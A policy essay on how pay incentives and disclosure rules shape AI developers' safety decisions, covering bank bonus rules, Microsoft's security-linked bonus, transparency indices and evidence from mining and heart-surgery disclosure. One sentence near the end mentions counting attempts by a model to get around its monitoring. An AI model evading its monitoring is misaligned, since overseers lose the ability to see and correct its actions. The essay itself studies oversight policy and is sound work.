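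Regulators restricted bankers' bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis because bankers could earn them on risky deals years before the losses appeared. European rules approved in 2010 required banks to defer 40% to 60% of bonuses for at least three years, according to Euromoney's *Remuneration*. The EU also capped bonuses at 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed.

Some evidence from banking suggests that pay affects risk-taking. A study by DeYoung and colleagues, described by the World Economic Forum (2015), found that the incentives in American bank chief executives' contracts helped explain how much risk their banks took the following year. The link was strongest at the largest banks. But boards that want more risk may also choose contracts that encourage it, so the contracts may not be the cause. Even if incentives do affect risk, it does not follow that restricting them works.

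The evidence for pay restrictions is weaker. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) report some signs that the new rules were associated with lower risk at banks, and evidence that the bonus cap hurt performance. Their own study, *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, examined six large British banks from 2014 to 2019. For the bankers most affected by the cap, total pay grew as fast as before, but more of it came as salary. They also found tentative evidence that longer deferral was associated with higher total pay, perhaps because people want compensation for waiting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) states that no empirical evidence shows that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk.

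The shift from bonuses to salary would matter less for AI evaluators than for executives. A fixed salary is roughly what Scholl wants for evaluators, because it doesn't rise when the company releases a model. It is more of a problem for executives, because the company can't easily cancel a salary after finding misconduct.

Deferring pay for longer doesn't always improve risk management. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, a theoretical paper by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, finds that a moderate legal requirement to defer pay reliably improves risk management only if managers have good enough opportunities elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information about their work emerges. Very strict requirements make risk management worse. AI staff have excellent alternatives, which favours moderate deferral, but nobody has tested the model on AI companies. In October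 2025, the UK cut the wait for senior bankers' full bonuses from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025).

Bank rules also often require part of a bonus to be in shares, so that bankers' pay depends on the bank's long-term results. Doing the same for AI evaluators would strengthen the conflict of interest that cash pay is meant to remove. If Alder defers an evaluator's bonus, it should hold the money in cash.

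Malus works only if boards are willing to use it. Most of Australia's 100 largest listed companies include it in their executive pay plans but have rarely applied it, according to Guerdon Associates' *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* (2019). Executives may rarely misbehave, or boards may avoid confronting those who do.

OpenAI's exit agreements show a different danger, which is that a company with broad power to cancel an employee's pay can use it against a critic as well as against someone who hid a failed test. A fair rule would list the grounds for cancelling pay, such as falsifying a test or ignoring a required safeguard, and explicitly exclude criticism and honest mistakes. An evaluator who could lose years of pay after any accident might also recommend delay every time, and managers would learn to ignore her.

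### Pay and rare catastrophes

A bonus for avoiding catastrophe would usually pay careless managers at an AI company as much as careful ones, because even a careless company may go years without a catastrophe. If its choices create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Drilling companies, by contrast, record injuries every year, and banks eventually see their bad loans. Deferring the bonus for longer would help only if the harm appeared before the deferral period ended, and no clawback could recover enough to cover a catastrophe.

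Pay tied to managing these risks has to depend mainly on what people did before anyone knew the outcome. Alder could make executives' bonuses conditional on running the promised tests on time, giving the full results to the people who decide on release, and resolving every serious warning in writing. An auditor could check all of this, though the conditions would be only as strict as Alder's framework.

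Staff could still complete the steps carelessly or choose tests that the model will pass. Outside testers could catch some of this, especially if their pay did not depend on the result. Alder would also need to ensure that evaluators don't lose money when they find a problem, and the simplest way is to pay them in cash. The case for cash pay rests more on calculations of evaluators' financial conflict of interest than on evidence from other industries, since the studies of bankers mostly concern people who take risks, while evaluators assess them.

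## What developers disclose about pay and safety

California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not expressly require AI developers to publish how they pay the people who make safety decisions. American securities law makes listed companies explain how they pay their top executives, but this requirement does not cover most evaluators and release managers. Microsoft has published an unusually detailed example of safety-linked pay. In its 2025 financial year, cybersecurity accounted for about 11% of its chief executive's bonus and 1% of his total pay.

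### Pay in the AI laws

Pay is not among the ten matters that California requires a framework to cover, and New York and Illinois use the same list. If Alder, the imaginary large developer, has a rule that cancels a manager's bonus for skipping a promised test, it could describe that rule under internal governance practices, which is one of the ten, or describe only its safety committee there.

Alder's lawyers would probably prefer to leave a pay rule out of its safety framework. Once the rule is in the framework, California could fine Alder for ignoring it, and Alder would have to publish its reasons for any material change. Alder could drop the same rule from a staff handbook without telling anyone outside the company. A pay rule in a framework would therefore be more credible than one in a handbook, but companies have little reason to put it there.

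New York's Department of Financial Services could write a rule asking developers to disclose more. The department also supervises banks, and in 2016 it issued guidance on bank employees' incentive pay after Wells Fargo staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission.

The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) does mention incentives. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists several signs of one, such as leaders explaining the framework to staff and employees being able to challenge decisions about risk. Another sign is "setting incentives" and giving safety staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments. Paying evaluators in cash would fit this description well.

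But these are only examples, so a company could argue that it has a healthy risk culture without changing anyone's pay. Measure 8.3 also doesn't expressly require a company to publish its incentives.

The AI Office might still learn about Alder's bonus rules. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to include a high-level description of the measures a company uses to follow the Code's safety chapter. If Alder relied on bonus rules to meet Measure 8.3, it should arguably describe them in the framework, which the AI Office receives unredacted. However, Measure 1.1 doesn't specifically list pay, and the public might never see the description.

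### What listed companies must explain

Item 402(b) of Regulation S-K, a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires listed companies to explain what they want executive pay to reward, how they set each part of it and why. It covers the "named executive officers", normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three other highest-paid executives. A company can keep a performance target secret if publishing it would cause competitive harm, but must then explain how difficult the target is to reach.

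Item 402(s) covers pay policies for all employees, but only if the resulting risks are "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect" on the company. A bonus for releasing an AI model closely fits one of its examples, a bonus that staff receive for completing a task even though the income and risk from that task last much longer.

Item 402(s) is weak for AI because it concerns harm to the company rather than to the public. If a bonus scheme contributes to a 1% chance of a catastrophe, the expected harm to the public could be enormous, yet the company could reasonably conclude that serious harm to its own business is unlikely. It would then not have to disclose the risk or publish its conclusion.

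Many companies publish a brief reassurance about pay and risk. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), sent to shareholders before their annual vote, mentions a yearly assessment of pay-related risks and describes executive pay as designed not to encourage "unnecessary and excessive risk taking". A reader can't tell from this whether the assessment covered the risk that someone would release a dangerous model to earn a bonus.

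Both items do not apply to private companies that have not registered shares with the SEC. Smaller listed companies are also exempt, as are newly listed companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion, the 2025 threshold. If Birch, the imaginary smaller developer, reached $600 million in revenue and then listed its shares, it could therefore have to publish a safety framework but not a full explanation of executive pay.

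Item 402(b) also leaves out nearly everyone below the top executives. In November 2026, Microsoft changed how it pays staff in Azure, its cloud computing division. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* describes the change using a memo that Bloomberg had seen. Top performers will get larger share awards, and managers will hold formal discussions with those who fall short. Microsoft promised in the memo to recognise "exceptional impact". It does not have to tell the public whether delaying a launch counts as impact, which matters a great deal to an engineer who finds a serious flaw.

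The SEC may require listed companies to disclose less. It held a roundtable in June 2025 on whether executive-pay disclosures had become too long and costly, and in January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on a wider reform of Regulation S-K. Shorter documents would be welcome, but a reform that required only information material to investors might make it harder to learn about pay incentives that mainly endanger people other than investors.

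### What EU banks publish

Banks in the EU have to disclose much more about pay and risk. Article 450 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation covers staff whose work materially affects a bank's risk, including those who aren't executives. A large bank must publish:

- how it decides on their pay, and how pay relates to performance;
- how it adjusts pay for risk, and its rules on deferral;
- total fixed and variable pay for senior managers and other risk-takers, with the number of people in each group;
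- how much deferred pay it awarded, released and reduced because of performance;
- how many people earned at least €1 million, in bands.

These figures let outsiders see whether a bank ever uses its power to cut pay. If a bank has a strict malus policy but reports no reductions for ten years, readers can ask whether its staff behaved very well or the policy has little effect.

The bank rules also show that a regulator can require information about pay below executive level without publishing individual salaries. But banks have many years of data on loans and trading losses, and AI developers lack comparable data. An AI developer could report who receives risk-adjusted pay and how much it withheld, but would find it harder to show that the adjustment matched the risk.

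American law provides a precedent for giving such information only to officials. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required financial regulators to write rules under which large financial institutions would report their incentive pay arrangements to the regulators. Agencies proposed rules in 2011, 2016 and 2024, but none had become final by the end of 2025. Leaving the details of a law to several agencies can evidently delay disclosure for many years.

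### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft began linking executive pay more closely to cybersecurity after a 2023 intrusion in which hackers based in China broke into email accounts it hosted for US officials. A government review board blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft. Microsoft's 2024 *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* describes the Secure Future Initiative, the programme the company set up in response to improve its defences. In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses.

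Individual performance makes up 30% of the target bonus for the chief executive, Satya Nadella, so security makes up 10%. His target bonus for the 2025 financial year was $7.5 million, three times his $2.5 million salary. The table combines the published weights and scores to show what each part earned him. The maximum score for each of the last three parts was 200%.

| Part of the bonus | Weight | Score | Payment |
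|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56 million |

Nadella therefore earned about 11% of his bonus for security. Windows Central reports his total pay as $96.5 million, of which the security payment was about 1.1%. If the board had given him a zero for security, he would still have received a bonus of $8.5 million, or 113% of his target. A perfect security score would have added $1.5 million to that.

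Most of his pay came from share awards with a target value of $50 million. Microsoft based these entirely on revenue growth, adjusted for its total shareholder return relative to other large companies. Growth in Azure and other cloud services, which include AI services, had a 35% weight. This was worth $17.5 million at target, about 23 times the amount tied to security.

Security carries more weight in the bonuses of the other top executives, because individual performance makes up half of theirs. If one-third of that half depends on security, then security accounts for about 17% of the target bonus. For the finance chief, Amy Hood, that would be about $417,000 of a $2.5 million target. Her target share award was $19.5 million.

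Microsoft reports one combined operational result for each of these executives, without a separate security score. The result was 156.67% for Hood, Smith and the sales chief, Judson Althoff, and 140% for the marketing chief, Takeshi Numoto. An outsider therefore can't tell whether any of them did badly on security and made up for it in other areas.

The reasons for Nadella's 140% are also hard to assess. Microsoft cites the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on the Secure Future Initiative, progress on all six parts of the programme, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These mainly describe effort. But for the financial part of the bonus, Microsoft gives a threshold, target, maximum and result for each measure. For example, the target for operating income was $122.75 billion and the result was $128.84 billion. Microsoft may have good reasons to keep some security targets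 private, but it could probably publish the share of known serious flaws that it fixed on time.

An annual bonus would normally count a cyberattack in the year it happens, even if the flaws behind it are older. In July 2025, just after Microsoft's financial year ended, hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software to break into companies and government agencies, so the attack would normally count towards the following year's bonus. Microsoft can recover executives' pay after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, but an undiscovered software flaw may involve neither.

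The largest known security-related change to Nadella's pay came before the new formula. For the 2024 financial year, he asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of his responsibility for Microsoft's response to security threats. He received a bonus of about $5.2 million, roughly half of what it would otherwise have been. The cut was about five times as large as his whole security payment the next year. This suggests that a board's discretion can affect pay more than a 10% weight, but shareholders could not have predicted the cut from a published rule.

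Microsoft's bonus rewards cybersecurity, which is only one part of AI safety. Better security could help protect model weights from theft, but it would not show whether Microsoft had tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge or whether someone had ignored a warning before release.

The assessment of Nadella's work on AI emphasizes growth. Of his five listed achievements that directly concern AI, three are about building capacity or attracting users, including more than 100 million monthly users for the company's Copilot apps. One is about education and training, and another is about AI policy, including "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". The assessment of Smith also credits him with supporting responsible AI practices. But Microsoft gives neither of these two responsible AI achievements its own weight, so their effect on pay could be tiny.

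### The 2026 statement

Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page links to the company's latest proxy statement, for a meeting on 8 December. Satya Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*, citing the Seattle Times, reports a cash bonus of $10.3 million and share awards of $77.5 million.

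If Microsoft kept the same target, the 10% weight and the 200% limit, he could have earned at most $1.5 million for security, or about 15% of his bonus and 1.7% of his total pay.

Constantin also relays a report that weaker Xbox revenue reduced Nadella's cash bonus, but Rediff reports that the bonus rose from the year before. In 2025, Xbox revenue had a 15% weight in his share awards and was not a separate measure for his cash bonus. Both accounts could be right if other results more than offset the weaker Xbox revenue, or if Microsoft changed its formula.

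### What the other developers reveal

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has tied top executives' performance shares to its shareholder return relative to other large American companies. AI safety can affect that return only if investors notice a problem and care enough to sell. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, was not among the named executives in Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement, so investors could study the finance chief's pay in detail but not that of Hassabis.

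Mark Zuckerberg has taken a $1 salary and no bonus from Meta for years, so a safety condition on his bonus would have no effect. His incentives come from the shares he already owns. In 2019, however, Meta, then called Facebook, told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress against major social problems facing the internet and the company. This was a broad goal rather than a safety test, but it shows that a very large technology company can apply such a measure well below executive level.

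OpenAI is still privately owned, so it does not publish a yearly proxy statement. The nonprofit that controls it files a tax return, Form 990, which lists the pay of its officers and directors. Filers must state whether the organisation gave certain people pay that depended on revenue or net earnings, but the form has no similar question about safety. Even a complete answer would reveal little about how the engineers and evaluators who work for OpenAI's business are paid.

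Anthropic became subject to the rules for listed companies in November 2026. The listing condition on Dario Amodei's 2025 share units rewarded him for taking the company public, regardless of the quality of its safety work. In 2027, Anthropic will have to explain its top executives' pay in its first full round of annual disclosures. It could also describe incentives for its safety staff there, but Item 402(b) won't require that.

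In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This limits one way of using money to silence employees, but it does not show how much their shares or bonuses depend on a model release.

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Item 402(b) would cover the pay of SpaceX's top executives, including Elon Musk, but might not cover the person who decides whether a new Grok model is safe. A larger parent company can therefore make the incentives inside its AI business harder to see, even when it has to disclose more overall.

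Job advertisements disclose a little about pay. California requires employers with at least 15 staff to include a salary range in each advertisement, so outsiders can often see the range for an evaluator. Employers don't have to include the value of shares or the rules for bonuses. At a company that pays as heavily in shares as OpenAI, the advertised salary could be less than half of an employee's income.

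These companies publish different amounts of information about pay because disclosure rules depend on a company's ownership and an employee's job title. An evaluator, a release manager and a chief executive can all handle a dangerous test result, but the public may see only the chief executive's incentives. One company, Microsoft, is also too small a sample to show how the whole industry links AI to executive pay.

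### Proposals to disclose more

Few proposals specifically aim to make AI developers' safety incentives public. The closest ones mainly address the power to take pay away from critics. In a July 2024 letter, five US senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked OpenAI about its exit agreements. They also asked it to commit to removing any other contract terms it could use to penalise staff for raising concerns, including the power to exclude them from share sales. The letter asked one company for a public explanation and did not create a continuing duty.

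A month earlier, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, had published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to retaliate for risk-related criticism by interfering with pay that employees had already earned. If a company published the grounds on which it can cancel employees' shares, employees could more easily check whether the company had accepted this principle.

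Shareholders can also request information. Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement included six shareholder proposals. Three directly concerned AI, covering censorship by generative AI, oversight of the data used for AI, and the use of AI in oil and gas production. None requested a report on how pay affects safety decisions, and the board opposed all six.

The investment firm Zevin Asset Management asked Alphabet for a report on including sustainability measures, such as diversity, in executive pay, but shareholders rejected the proposal in 2018. Shareholders could make a similar request about AI safety, but Alphabet's founders control a majority of the votes. Outside investors in private companies have even less chance of forcing a public answer.

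Legislators could instead create a new disclosure duty in an AI law. They could add pay to the governance practices that a framework must describe, and require a yearly summary of the results. The duty would apply equally to private and listed developers, since it would depend on how dangerous a company's models are rather than on whether its shares are publicly traded.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

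A useful disclosure would let readers work out how recommending a delay affects an employee's income. The table compares Microsoft's 2025 security bonus with an example of what Alder could publish.

| Question | Microsoft's security bonus | Alder's possible disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the rule cover? | Five named executives | All executives, release managers and evaluators, with the number in each group |
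| What does it measure? | Categories such as finding and reducing cybersecurity risks | Whether staff ran each promised test, passed on the full results and answered serious warnings in writing |
| How much pay depends on it? | 10% of the chief executive's target bonus | The whole annual bonus for executives and release managers, and none for evaluators |
| Who judges it? | Independent directors for the chief executive, and the compensation committee for the others | A board committee, using evidence from a team outside the release process |
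| What results does the company publish? | A separate security score for the chief executive, but only a combined operational score for the others | The number of people who lost pay, the total amount and the general reasons |

Alder could report, for instance, that the rule covered 60 people and that the board cut the bonuses of three of them by a total of $450,000. It could add that two had approved a release before a test was complete and one had left a serious warning unanswered. Outsiders would learn much more from this than from a statement that Alder "considers safety when awarding bonuses", and an auditor would have dates and decisions to check.

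Alder should also publish the typical share of evaluators' pay that comes as company stock, and when they can sell it. Disclosing only bonuses could make evaluators' incentives look better than they are. Suppose an evaluator can earn a $50,000 bonus for thorough work but owns $1.5 million in Alder shares. If a warning cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $75,000, more than the entire bonus.

Alder should also list the grounds for cancelling awards before they are paid out (malus) and for reclaiming them afterwards (clawback), and say whether criticism of the company can affect vested shares or access to share sales. If an executive can cancel an award at his own discretion, the company should disclose that too. OpenAI's former exit agreements show that a power to cancel pay can matter to employees even if the company never uses it.

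Disclosing exceptions is as important as disclosing the main rule. If the board waives a condition because a competitor is about to release a similar model, Alder should report the waiver and the amount it paid. Otherwise, a company could advertise a strict safety condition and waive it whenever it became expensive.

### Privacy, gaming and boilerplate

Publishing pay data could reveal what individuals were paid, especially on a small safety team. If Alder has six evaluators and reports that one lost $80,000, colleagues could probably identify that person. Alder could publish the rules for everyone but give payment totals only for groups of at least ten people. It could also combine smaller groups or several years of results, and give the exact figures to an auditor. The EU uses totals and pay bands for banks, which suggests that this is practical.

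Privacy is a weaker reason to hide the rules themselves. A company can disclose that release managers lose their bonuses if they skip a test without revealing anyone's salary. Listed companies already publish much more personal information about their top executives.

Companies may also worry that staff will game a published measure. But employees usually need to know how to earn a bonus, so they can game the measure even if it isn't public. Publication could help, because an outside expert might notice that the company rewards the number of tests regardless of their quality.

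The more serious danger is that a board will choose an easy target to avoid embarrassment. It could, for example, reward managers for completing safety training and then report a perfect score. Publishing the target and the evidence would make this easier to spot. If publishing the details early would help someone manipulate a test, the company could withhold them until the year ends, as companies often do with financial targets.

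Boilerplate would probably be the most common problem. Lawyers have good reason to prefer statements too vague to be proved wrong, and Item 402(s) leaves plenty of room for them. Requiring companies to disclose a few specific facts, particularly the percentage of pay at risk, who judges the result and the amount withheld, would leave less room. Companies should be allowed to report zero, for example by stating that "No employee's pay depends on completing safety tests." Readers would learn more from that than from a page about the company's commitment to responsible AI.

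The cost of disclosing pay information should be modest for a large frontier developer, which already knows its bonus rules and keeps payment records. The developer would need to define who counts as an evaluator or release manager, and someone would still need to check the information. Illinois's auditors could check it from 2028 if the developer included its pay rules in its framework, but a separate disclosure might need its own audit requirement.

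## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

Public promises and deadlines have led AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but nobody has yet shown that publishing a framework makes a company safer. Disclosure has changed conduct in some other industries. At American mines, injuries fell by about 13% after a law made owners include safety records in their financial reports. But when two states published death rates for heart surgery, doctors became more reluctant to operate on the sickest patients.

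### From publication to a safer decision

For disclosure to change what a company does, the company must publish useful information, someone outside must understand it and be able to reward or punish the company, and the company must respond. If any of these steps fails, the company can carry on as before.

About half the steps in this chain occurred in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project understood OpenAI's documents well enough to allege a breach, but it has no power to penalise the company. The only known response was OpenAI's promise to clarify its framework's wording.

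| Who could act on a disclosure | What they could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy from a safer developer, or write safety terms into a contract | A catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not customers |
| Investors | Sell shares or question the board | They care mainly about losses to the company |
| Insurers | Charge more, or refuse cover | They have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price |
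| Staff | Object, resign or report a breach | They may lose money or their careers |
| Regulators | Investigate and fine | They have few technical experts, and the US state laws mostly hold a company to its own framework |
| Legislators | Turn good practice into law | They act slowly, and companies lobby them |

Staff are probably best placed to take the second step, because they can compare a published claim with what they see at work. Customers and investors usually need a journalist or researcher to explain a technical document.

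There is a little evidence that a company's customers affect how much it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on disclosure, and the top three all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions than consumers do. But three companies are too few to establish a link, and these three may disclose more for other reasons.

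The most visible users of disclosure so far have been legislators, who modeled SB 53 on the voluntary frameworks. Disclosure can therefore affect companies indirectly, by showing lawmakers what is feasible, even if no customer reads a framework.

### Promises made in Seoul and at the White House

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and ten met that deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, and Naver published one in summer 2024. The other six (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI) published in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

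*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, cites a civil society tracker that checked the sixteen companies after the deadline. The tracker judged that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

Four more companies joined later, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, have published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI. Excluding those two, twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks.

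The rush in February 2025 suggests that the deadline led at least some companies to publish when they did. They faced no fine for missing it, but they had made a specific public promise that anyone could check by looking at their websites. The Seoul promises about conduct, such as stopping if no safeguard was good enough, are much harder to check.

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

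A low score could mean that a company broke its promises or that it kept them without telling anyone. The researchers acknowledge that, after more than two years, public information still leaves companies' actions highly uncertain. They blame vague wording and a basic design flaw: the White House created no way to monitor the commitments or report on them.

### Three editions of a transparency index

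The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their policy on whistleblowers. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT created it to encourage companies to share more, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). They have changed their method twice, which makes the trend in scores hard to interpret.

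| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | The 100 indicators | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team's own search | Original set | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Same set | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, and the team's search for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

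Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly. On average, each company made new information public for 16.6 of the indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concluded that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. That seems fair, since some companies first published the information in reports they wrote for the index. Similarly, in the 2025 edition, the average score rose by almost 10 points after the team sent companies their draft scores and discussed them, though partly because companies pointed out information the team had missed.

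Wan and colleagues interpret the 17-point fall in 2025 as a loss of earlier progress, but their figures only partly support this because they also made the test harder. For example, a company could previously earn a point for broadly describing its model's capabilities, but now it must list the ones it specifically trained the model to have. Only nine indicators stayed the same, so a company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points.

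Better evidence of a retreat is that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score remained one of the highest. The index can embarrass companies into publishing more, but participation is voluntary, and the share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its staff were too busy.

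The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If they are right, public rankings may discourage extreme secrecy without pushing the most important developers to disclose much more.

IBM's score of 95 measures openness, not safety. Many of the indicators cover subjects such as data and energy. Companies did poorly on the indicators most closely related to severe risk, earning an average of 32% of the points on risks and 37% on the measures they took to reduce them.

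### Fuller documents and mixed conduct

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published new or updated frameworks that were more complete as American and European compliance dates approached. Several of these documents appeared between March and May 2026, shortly before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. That timing is consistent with companies responding to the legal deadlines, but new models and new risks would also have led them to revise their frameworks.

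The institute's overall grades, which cover conduct as well as documents, did not improve in the same way. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from D to D+, Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed the same, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI fell from D to F. The grades are not perfectly comparable because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, but the other 35 carried over. Four of the five companies did not raise their grade while all five were writing more about safety.

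The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges in their new documents to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger limit. So a framework can cover more subjects and explain them better while committing the company to less.

Better evidence of safer conduct would be a company delaying a release, fixing a weakness or running an extra test because it had to publish. OpenAI delayed Astra, but the delay also followed the Hugging Face break-in, so an outsider can't tell whether disclosure caused it. That would require knowing what OpenAI would have done under a private framework, and no company has published that kind of evidence.

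### Mine safety in financial reports

The best evidence that disclosure can improve safety comes from American mining. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also file a notice within four business days.

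The safety regulator already published this information on its website, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could therefore measure the effect of making public information more visible. It compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. It measured the change in each group after the law took effect and attributed the difference between the two changes to the reporting rule.

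At the mines covered by the rule, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to other mines, and injuries per hour worked fell by about 13%. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests the owners accepted slower work in return for more safety.

This design works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference between them in the ten years before the law. They also found that the two groups responded in the same way to a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that SEC-registered owners simply react more strongly to public anger.

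Minor citations did not increase at mines whose owners had to report serious ones, so inspectors do not seem to have gone easier on those companies by recording serious violations as minor. The fall in injuries is probably real too, because the financial reports focus on citations and companies therefore had little reason to hide ordinary injuries.

It is less clear why the rule worked. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after an imminent-danger notice, and that mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' routine safety disclosures, and only limited evidence of a reaction to accidents that killed several people. Both results could be right, because an urgent notice is more alarming than a table in a quarterly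 report. Managers may also have acted for reasons unrelated to share prices, since the rule made senior executives sign off on their company's safety record every quarter and let them compare it with their rivals'.

The study suggests that it matters both where a company publishes information and how much it publishes. SB 53 lets developers put their reports on their own websites, where few investors are likely to look. Listed developers could repeat the main facts in their financial reports at little extra cost.

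### Toxic chemicals and heart surgery

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known case of regulation by disclosure. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release every year, and the government publishes the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

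Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999. The drop is weaker evidence than the mining study because every large factory in the covered industries had to report, which left no good comparison group, and Congress tightened other pollution rules in the same period. The factories also estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the monitors did not show the large reductions that companies reported.

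Report cards for heart surgery show how disclosure can backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York reported that its adjusted rate fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But the adjustment could not account for everything a surgeon knew about a patient, so a surgeon could improve the published rate by turning away people who looked likely to die.

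Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country before and after publication, including patients who never had the operation. Surgeons shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and sicker patients had worse outcomes, at least in the short run. The published number had improved partly because it left out the people whom surgeons turned away.

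An AI developer could do something similar by deciding that a risky model falls outside its framework, much as xAI treated a coding model as exempt from its limit on dishonesty. The developer's record for covered models would then look better without any model becoming safer.

### Why AI is a harder case

Mines produce injuries every year, so Christensen and colleagues could detect a 13% change. AI catastrophes are too rare for researchers to detect a similar effect by counting them. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and disclosure cuts that by 13%, to 0.87%. A researcher would need to observe more than 80,000 company-years with disclosure, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

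Researchers could count smaller events instead, such as jailbreaks or attempts by a model to get around its monitoring. But they have no agreed measure comparable to injuries per hour worked. As with Boeing's internal safety reports, a higher count might also reflect better reporting rather than greater danger.

Developers also write the standard they report against. Under SB 53, a developer can reduce its chance of a breach by promising less, so a low number of recorded breaches could mean careful work, a framework that promises little, or poor detection. Mine owners can't reduce their citations this way, because Congress and the regulator write the safety rules and government inspectors apply them.

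Researchers also lack a good comparison group. California's law covers all the largest developers at once, and smaller companies differ from them in money, staff and the power of their models. The New York and Illinois laws will not help much, since they cover largely the same companies. A researcher could make comparisons within one company, such as between tests it must report and tests it need not, but would need internal records.

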